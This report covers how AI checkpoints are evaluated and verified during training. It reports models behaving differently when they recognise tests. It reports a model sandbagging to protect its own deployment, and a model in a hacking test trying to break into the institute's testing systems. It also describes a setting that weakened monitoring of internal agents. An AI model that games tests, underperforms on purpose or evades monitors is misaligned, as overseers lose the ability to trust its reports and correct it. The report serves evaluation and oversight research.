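NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports the gain for a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters. The best of three averages scored 2 to 4 points above the raw checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. The difference shrank once the learning rate began to fall. NVIDIA estimates that averaging can save up to 16% of pretraining computation compared with a schedule of trial decays. Gains on single tests can be larger. In ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), averaging raised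 one model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 31.1 to 36.6 and a larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6.

Averaging weights also makes scores less noisy. *MaP* (2025) found that averaging four to eight checkpoints made training curves much steadier on most benchmarks. Averaging weights hardly delays the result, unlike averaging weekly scores. NVIDIA's longest average covered 500 billion of 25 trillion tokens, or less than two days of the example run.

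Checkpoint averaging has limits both early and late in training. After only 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's averages of widely spaced checkpoints did worse than the raw model because the weights were still changing too quickly. Averaging also can't predict the effect of text that the model hasn't been trained on yet. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality text when it began lowering the learning rate. In a run like that, both changes contribute to the final rise in scores, but averaging earlier checkpoints can predict only the gain from lowering the learning rate.

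An averaged checkpoint also does not reliably predict what the model will do after later stages of training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that the advantage of averaged checkpoints did not consistently last through further training. It recommends using averaging only for measurement and continuing the run from the latest raw checkpoint. Measurement is all a safety team needs from averaging, because a model whose raw checkpoint scores 47% may already be capable of scoring above an alert threshold of 50%. Averaging would reveal this and require only some extra storage.

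### Ability that later training and better tools bring out

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* compared the benefit of improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, with that of more pretraining. It measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If giving a model a web browser helps as much as using five times the pretraining computation, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the improvements surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

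Those figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, whose benchmarks may have made the improvements look larger than they were, and few of the models could be compared cleanly. A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining helps little on a particular test, rather than that the improvement helps a lot. But the finding shows why a safety team can't treat a raw checkpoint's score as the limit of its ability.

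Tian and colleagues provide a newer and more direct measurement, though that was not their purpose. They tested a 16-billion-parameter model after pretraining and again after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers).

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.3 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.2 | 31.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.9 | 85.9 |
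| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 70.7 | 72.8 |

The MATH score rose by 26 points and the MMLU score by only 2. A single allowance for later training would therefore be far too small for some abilities and too large for others. Hacking and laboratory planning both involve long chains of reasoning, so scores on them may rise more like the MATH score, but a developer would have to measure this. The table also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add much more ability and, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed, barely changes pretraining loss.

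Whether a test can reveal these gains early depends on where they come from. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it can already do from training that extends what it can do. A developer can look for the first kind of gain by giving the model many attempts at each task. Prompting can't reveal an ability the model doesn't have yet, so for the second kind the developer has to test again after the training.

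Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that elicitation should match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It adds that elicitation can always be improved, and that how much effort is enough remains an open question. A published score therefore means little without a description of the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without this information is a claim about only one test configuration.

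### How much elicitation fits into a quick test

Computation is rarely the obstacle. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would cost about $830 and take less than an hour on 500 chips. Extra attempts can run in parallel, but longer reasoning delays the result. Giving each agent 10 million tokens instead of 1 million would raise the price of the example benchmark from $5,600 to $56,000. A large developer can afford that, but the longest attempts would take more than two days, which is too slow for a daily test but not for a weekly one.

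Skilled work by staff is harder to include, because they can't study the failed attempts and improve the tools for every checkpoint. A quick test can use only elicitation methods that are already automated, such as a standard fine-tune, a few prompt formats and agent tools developed for an earlier model. Those tools may work poorly with the new model.

Developers can partly correct for this with relatively little work by doing full elicitation once, on an earlier checkpoint, and measuring how much the quick test misses. If the quick test gives 30% and full elicitation gives 42%, the gap is 12 points. The alert threshold in the earlier example was 50%, which is right only if scores are accurate. Subtracting 12 points for missing elicitation and 3 for the learning rate would lower it to 35%. The developer would have to accept more false alarms and measure the gap again after any major change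 in training.

Google DeepMind's framework allows this sort of adjustment, since the company can lower its alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework at only 25% for explaining how it allows for later improvements. The review calls for the company to show the forecasts behind the buffer. It also warns that reasoning models make the problem worse, because users can often increase a model's ability by paying for longer reasoning.

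The largest gap mentioned so far was in the hacking test, where better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%. No reasonable buffer would have covered that 66-point gap. A buffer based on past gaps protects against ordinary improvements in tools, but not against a breakthrough like that one.

### Leaked questions

Benchmarks published on the internet can end up in a model's training data, sometimes with the answers. Developers try to remove them. For one set of programming problems, NVIDIA deleted solutions that exactly matched a benchmark's, then used a small model to compare the remaining problems with benchmark questions and deleted the most similar ones. A translated or thoroughly reworded question could still pass such a filter.

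Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand problems to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the original questions tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. The best models of the time showed little sign of this.

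If test questions leak into the training data, the score could rise in a way that looks like a sudden gain in ability, because the model may train on many copies of them in the same week. The easiest check is to change the numbers or names in old questions and see whether the score falls. Software can do this for maths and programming, but experts have to rewrite virology questions, so developers have more reason to keep the original virology questions secret.

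### Training towards the test

A developer can inflate a benchmark score even if none of the test questions appear in the training data. People who see the same benchmark every day use it to choose training text, learning rates and model designs, and some of their choices will suit the benchmark better than real work.

The winning checkpoint's score is too high partly because of chance. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and each measured score has an independent error of 2.2 points, the standard error for 500 questions at a score of 50%. The best of the ten will score about 3.4 points too high on average. If all the versions answer the same questions, they share some of the error and the effect is smaller. Scoring the winner again on new questions removes the effect, as long as nobody uses those questions to choose the winner.

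Training text can also imitate a test. NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval and used them to generate about 15 million practice problems with solutions. In a separate experiment, it added 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's pretraining. The model's MMLU score rose from 77.22 to 77.51. A small set of algorithm problems also raised scores on three programming tests by 1 to 2 points.

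These gains are modest, and they don't show that the models became worse at anything else. A maths contest score also rose in the multiple-choice experiment, so the practice may have taught something useful. But the work shows that a benchmark can easily shape training even when a developer filters out its exact questions. Liu and colleagues had a related problem when they chose training text for their model. Of five proposed changes, one clearly helped on one collection of benchmarks, and none clearly helped on another. The team adopted that change and a second one that showed a benefit only on particular tasks.

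The simplest protection is a small private test that the training team never sees. If the public score rises by 6 points and the private one by only 2, some of the public gain may come from fitting the training to the public test. A private multiple-choice test of 500 questions would cost about 30 cents per checkpoint at the earlier prices, not counting the work of writing it. Its results also have to be kept from the people who choose the training text, or they will gradually start choosing text that raises the private score too.

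Models can also raise their own scores by cheating. UK AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute uses a monitor to count cheating attempts, and treats the count as a minimum because the monitor misses some. A developer could deliberately include a few impossible tasks inside a secure sandbox. If a checkpoint appeared to solve one, that would suggest cheating or a faulty grader. These tasks would cost no more to run than others.

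An inflated score on a test of dangerous abilities leads to an unnecessary investigation, but on a test of behaviour it can hide a real danger, because a high score there is a reason to let training continue. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, and that a safety claim is no more reliable than the test that supports it.

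### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers have observed it in a wide range of models, and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. This awareness may also become harder to detect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release testing, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

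A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looks for cases where noticing does change a model's behavior by having an investigator examine its internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's most recent models, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the scores.

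Two experiments give some idea of the effect, but they suggest different conclusions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. In some attempts, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the comparison because it seemed likely to show a difference, and calls the result tentative. Still, a 27-point drop could make an unsafe model look fairly safe.

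*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in OpenAI's tests than in similar situations in real use, and the gap was largest for models that often misjudged what the test was for. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered its score. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction it would respect in ordinary work.

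Behaviour scores can be too good or too bad, and the direction of the error may change from one model to the next, so trends within a training run are hard to interpret. If the cheating rate falls from 34% to 7% between two checkpoints, the model may have become less likely to cheat, or it may have become better at detecting tests. A simple check is to run the same tasks with and without a line that states their purpose, which doubles the number of attempts. A large difference shows that the score depends on what the model is told about the test, but a small difference doesn't prove that the model would behave the same way in real use.

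Short automated tests may be especially easy for a model to recognise. Thousands of prompts share the same wording, the sandbox contains only the files that the task needs, and the goal is unusually well defined because software has to check the result. If similar tasks appear in reinforcement learning, the model also gets a lot of practice with them. The experiments above don't show whether short tests are easier to recognise, since Hsu and Arnesen studied only long tasks and peralice reported the comparison for only one environment.

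The closest measurement suggests that length may matter less than these reasons imply. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to separate test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Models did better on agent tasks than on ordinary chats, although agent tasks are usually longer. An artificial file system may be a clearer sign of a test than a short question is. The study covered finished models, and a checkpoint from early in pretraining is probably much less likely to recognize a test or change its behavior in response.

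Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment as one of its methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. A checkpoint in training has no users, but developers can replay tasks that people gave to an earlier model. They can also build tests from the checkpoint's reinforcement learning records, though the model may recognise those tasks as training.

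### Deliberate underperformance

Recognising a test distorts a capability score much less, because the model still has to solve the problems. A checkpoint that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. However, a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then be too low, and even a highly capable model could score zero.

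*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes more worrying later evidence from Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, identified scenarios as traps, and underperformed to protect its own deployment.

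Frequent testing helps a little in detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because a sudden fall in score between two checkpoints is suspicious. But if a model began to sandbag just as it gained a dangerous ability, its scores would stay flat. Reading the model's reasoning can reveal a plan to fail, as long as the model writes the plan down.

A short fine-tune on correct answers is a stronger check for sandbagging, and it also brings out ability that is hidden for ordinary reasons. In December 2025, UK AISI reported on a game in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them with ten detection methods. Training on even a single correct demonstration reliably restored the models' full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Evaluators don't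 need to settle that question before comparing a model with a capability threshold, because the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

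## What outside verifiers can learn during a run

An outside verifier who receives a checkpoint's score faces the same errors as the developer, and also has to find out whether the score is genuine. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its week 8 checkpoint scored 41% on a hacking test with an alert threshold of 50%. Before comparing the two numbers, the regulator needs to know which weights the developer tested, whether it ran the agreed test, and whether the result was really 41%.

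### Ways to falsify a score

The developer could have tested the wrong weights, such as the checkpoint from week 5 or a copy it had trained to fail hacking tasks. A partial safeguard is a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. If the developer publishes each checkpoint's hash on the day it saves the checkpoint, it can later show that a test used the same file. But the hash doesn't show that the file came from that point in the training run. In week 8, the developer could have published the hash of week 5's weights.

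Even if the test runs on the right weights, the developer could weaken it by shortening the time limit or leaving out some tasks. If the developer saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to answer them or to fail them.

A developer can also mislead without reporting a false number, by choosing which results to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could report only the lowest of several results, which would be too low by chance alone.

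### Developer reports and remote access

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to test its own checkpoint and report the score. This adds no computation, reveals almost no secrets and can happen every day, but the outside verifier has to trust that the developer used the right weights, ran the right test and reported the real result. Legal penalties make lying riskier, and a false report may require several employees to stay silent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to help verify a wide range of claims.

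Remote access lets the evaluator, rather than the developer, score a checkpoint's answers. The developer loads the checkpoint onto a server, and the evaluator sends it questions over the internet. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI reviews assessors' detailed publications for confidentiality and accuracy before they appear.

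Under this arrangement, the evaluator sees the answers but can't tell which weights produced them, since the server could pass the questions to an older checkpoint. The developer can also read the questions, so a private test stays private only if the developer keeps a promise not to record it. The evaluator collects the model's answers, and enough of them could help a competitor train a similar model. The test needs no more computation than an internal one, and once the developer automates the upload, an evaluator can test every checkpoint.

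### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. They could take a checkpoint directly from the run's storage, check it against the training logs, and run a private test on the developer's computers. This would settle most doubts about the weights, the test and the result, provided the developer shows the evaluator its real systems.

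An embedded team could repeat the test at every checkpoint, because it would take them no longer than it would take the company's own staff. The main cost is labor. A team of six, like the one Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI, would work about 3,800 hours over four months. At $100 an hour, that is $380,000, or about 0.3% of the cost of the example training run.

This kind of access can also reveal problems that no remote test would find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without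 specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Verifiers who work on site may still lack the access they need. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

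In September 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. A few days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, whose pay does not depend on their findings, and who have full control over what they write. It also asks each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

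Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims, which match the questions Apollo plans to examine at OpenAI. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that no model ever tried to subvert its developers during internal use, but confirming it requires extensive access to usage records, and a capability score would provide no evidence for or against it.

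On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research describes its access as "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas. It won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what it could not examine.

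METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how little of an evaluator's evidence may reach the public. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers can still give weight to METR's judgement because METR saw the evidence, but they can't check the reasoning.

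### The dispute over access

Developers' best reason for limiting access is that some of their secrets are very easy to remember and pass on. A company can stop an evaluator from copying a terabyte of training data, but a better training method may fit into one overheard sentence. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

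On-site access can be safer than remote access to the same material. A remote evaluator studies a model's internal activity or fine-tunes it over an internet connection, which an attacker who steals the evaluator's password could also use. On site, the company controls the room, the computers and what leaves the building.

Companies also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. A court could order an evaluator to hand over its notes, and a company that volunteers for scrutiny takes on risks that its competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will mostly have to accept these risks, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would give no assurance. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators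 would disclose whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have withheld evidence that would help its competitors, but METR would have had to explain how much the missing evidence mattered.

The strongest argument for giving evaluators broad access is that they often can't know in advance what to ask for. For example, nobody would have asked to test the setting that disabled Anthropic's monitoring without first learning that it existed. Much narrower access may be enough for a routine capability score, and technology can replace some of the trust that would otherwise be needed.

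### Sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer gives each chip secret numbers, which the chip uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software the enclave is running. The attestation includes hashes of the software, which an outsider can compare with the hashes of a version they trust.

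*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test that runs inside an enclave. After checking the attestation, the auditor uploads an encrypted test and the developer uploads an encrypted model. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result. It then signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log. The developer never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and neither can change the result. If the log records every session, the developer also can't run ten tests and disclose only one.

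The prototype was slow because its enclaves could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. At that speed, one machine would need 31 days to process the 5 million tokens in the example multiple-choice test. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% uncompressed, so an audit could understate what the original model can do. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

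By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, inside an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They used held-back questions that no model had ever processed. They cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% overhead for such enclaves, but they did not measure the overhead of their own test and do not publish the model's score.

The software that runs a model can also contain secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. Doing this fully was too difficult for Gemini, which relies on proprietary Google components. AVERI, the institute that ran the evaluation with the benchmark's owner, knew this and accepted the arrangement.

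AVERI also had to trust Google's cloud and attestation services. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In this test Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation. A test on another company's cloud, with independent verification of the attestation, would be more convincing.

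Model size is another limit. At two bytes per weight, the example model's 100 billion active parameters take up 200 gigabytes, but the H100 in the test had 80 gigabytes of memory. Frontier models need many sealed chips working together, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. They found that legal agreements and code review were now a greater obstacle than computation. Once both sides have approved the code, testing another checkpoint of the same design should require little more than a new upload, so weekly tests look practical. Changing the code that runs the model would require a new review.

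### Cryptographic proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier relies on mathematics and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use zero-knowledge proofs for test scores. The developer converts the model into a long list of elementary calculations and publishes a hash of the model's weights. It then runs the test and produces, for each answer, a proof that weights matching the hash gave that answer to the question. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score without seeing the weights. The developer can report the answers immediately and supply the proofs later, so generating them doesn't have to delay a decision about the run.

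The scheme reveals the general type of model, and publishing the separate proofs also reveals every answer. A further proof can verify the total score without revealing the answers. In the basic version, the questions are public. This is a serious drawback for a repeated test because the developer could train on them before the next round, so evaluators would need new questions of equal difficulty each time.

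Proving which model produced a response used to be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which produces such proofs without revealing the model's weights, and suggested that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 for a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token.

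FlashProve works on passages of 1,024 tokens and by default proves only the single most probable next token. This makes it almost ideal for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, but poorly suited to long replies. At 111 tokens a second, one chip would take about 26 hours to process 10,000 questions, each in its own passage.

Larger models take longer. Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The table applies the reported overheads to the two tests from the earlier cost example.

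| Method | 10,000 multiple-choice questions | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | about $6 | $5,600 |
| GPU enclave (5% overhead) | about $6 | $5,900 |
| Enclave on ordinary processors (48 times) | $270 | $270,000 |
| FlashProve (70 to 95 times) | $390 to $530 | $390,000 to $530,000 |

A large developer could easily pay to prove the multiple-choice test every day, and 50 chips would finish the proof in about four to five hours. Proving the agent benchmark would be expensive, but the developer could afford it a few times per run. The length of each attempt is a greater obstacle than the cost, because an attempt takes a million tokens, about a thousand times as long as FlashProve's passages.

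Sable, Solberg's own system, proves whole replies in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, or two rounds of a 10,000-question test with one proof per question. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

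Both systems prove the behaviour of a slightly modified version of the original model, because exact proofs need whole-number arithmetic. For one model with 32 billion parameters, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. These scores are accurate enough to follow progress, but the difference could matter close to an alert threshold.

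A developer can save most of this computation by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of the same kind of calculation. The method then reveals the values along one path through the network. It is fast enough to use with any test, but each check examines only part of the calculation and reveals the weights along that path.

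### Connecting a checkpoint to its training run

Enclaves and proofs can show that a particular file of weights produced a score, but the file might come from an older or deliberately weakened model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed checking a model's origin using snapshots of the weights saved during training. An inspector picks one snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that the result matches the following snapshot.

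Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a version of this idea on small networks. The developer divides the run into short segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and publishes hashes of them. Only then does the inspector choose segments at random to repeat. If a share s of the segments is fake and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of missing every fake one is at most

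(1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of a training run's segments are fake and a verifier makes 10 checks, the run has a 35% chance of passing. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of such runs passed, partly because of chance and partly because the networks were so small that each run had few segments. Reducing the chance of passing to below 5% takes 29 checks.

Repeating the segments was the most effective part of SciCheck. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fake runs from statistics that the developer reported about each training step, but no statistical method did much better than chance. A dishonest developer could copy the statistics from an earlier, genuine part of the run.

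The 90-day example run would divide into 12,960 ten-minute segments. Repeating 29 of them would occupy all 32,000 chips for just under five hours and cost about $310,000, or 0.2% of the run. The inspector could spread these checks over the 13 weeks, repeating two or three segments a week. The developer must not know how many checks remain, because a developer that knew the last check was over could fake the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment an independent chance of being checked.

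The method has important gaps. In this example, a developer who altered only one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, would have about a 0.2% chance of being caught. SciCheck also doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model, although comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would fix this. Nguyen and colleagues used networks of at most 500,000 parameters, and even at that size GPUs did not always reproduce a segment exactly, so the inspector must tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for tampering.

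Whoever repeats a segment also needs the weights, training data and training code, the secrets developers protect most. Cryptography might eventually remove that need. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Preparing the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, preparing the example model's weights would take about three and a half to four hours, which is fast enough for a weekly checkpoint. But the proof itself took 130.6 seconds on the largest model for a sample of 512 tokens, which is almost none of the trillions of tokens in a frontier run.

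### Inspecting another country's run

A treaty inspector needs all of this to work even if a government is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could help countries test each other's models, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Repeating parts of a training run would require a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the model, which they call "a tall order". They expect most of the methods they review to need years of development, and suggest that physical inspections can often replace them until then.

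An inspector who verifies every score from a declared run still has to consider secret runs. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could count a country's AI chips, check the records of what each chip did, and calculate how much computing time is left unexplained. If a country has 100,000 chips like those in the example, and inspectors can account for 95% of their use over 90 days, the remaining 5% is 10.8 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A secret run of that size would exceed a treaty limit of 10²⁵ operations but not one of 10²⁶.

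Methods for spreading a run over many small data centres make it harder to count chips, because inspectors have to monitor small sites too. Better algorithms also make it harder. A limit based on test scores or loss would account for better algorithms, but inspectors can only measure models they know about. An agreement would therefore need both chip counts and tests.

### How much a genuine score proves

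The claim that a model has at least a certain ability needs the least evidence, since one genuine success is enough. It also needs less protection against fraud than other claims, because developers rarely benefit from making their models look more dangerous. Remote access is usually enough, because even if the developer's server secretly passed the task to another model, a success would still show that the developer has a system with that ability.

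Repeated tests can also give good evidence that progress has sped up, because errors that affect every checkpoint alike largely cancel out in a comparison. But scores can rise faster each month even when a model's ability grows at a constant rate. If a test follows the standard curve from item response theory, equal monthly gains in ability might raise the score from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%, which are gains of 7, 15 and 23 points. A verifier should therefore compare estimated ability, or use several tests of different difficulty, before concluding that progress has accelerated. These tests don't show why progress accelerated, which is one reason METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data.

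The claim that a model has not crossed a capability threshold is much weaker. Barnett and Thiergart name several assumptions behind it, including that evaluators have thought of all the important threats, that the proxy test measures the right ability, and that they have brought out the model's best performance. Suppose these three assumptions and a fourth, that the score is genuine, each have an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is 66%. Perfect enclaves or proofs would guarantee that the score is genuine, but this would raise the chance only to 73% because the other three assumptions would remain uncertain.

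A low score is more convincing when far below the threshold. If a checkpoint can't complete the first step of any hacking task, even with good tools and many attempts, a moderate error in the test probably doesn't matter. A score just below the threshold supports almost no conclusion, and that is also where the developer has the strongest reason to manipulate it. Verifiers should therefore save their most expensive checks for checkpoints near a threshold.

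Repeated automated tests during a run cannot show that the finished model will be safe, because later training will change its weights and can add abilities or change how it behaves. Its safety will also depend on who can use it, which tools it can reach, and whether anyone responds to monitoring alerts. Embedded evaluators can examine some of these arrangements during the run, but they have to check them again once the model is in use.
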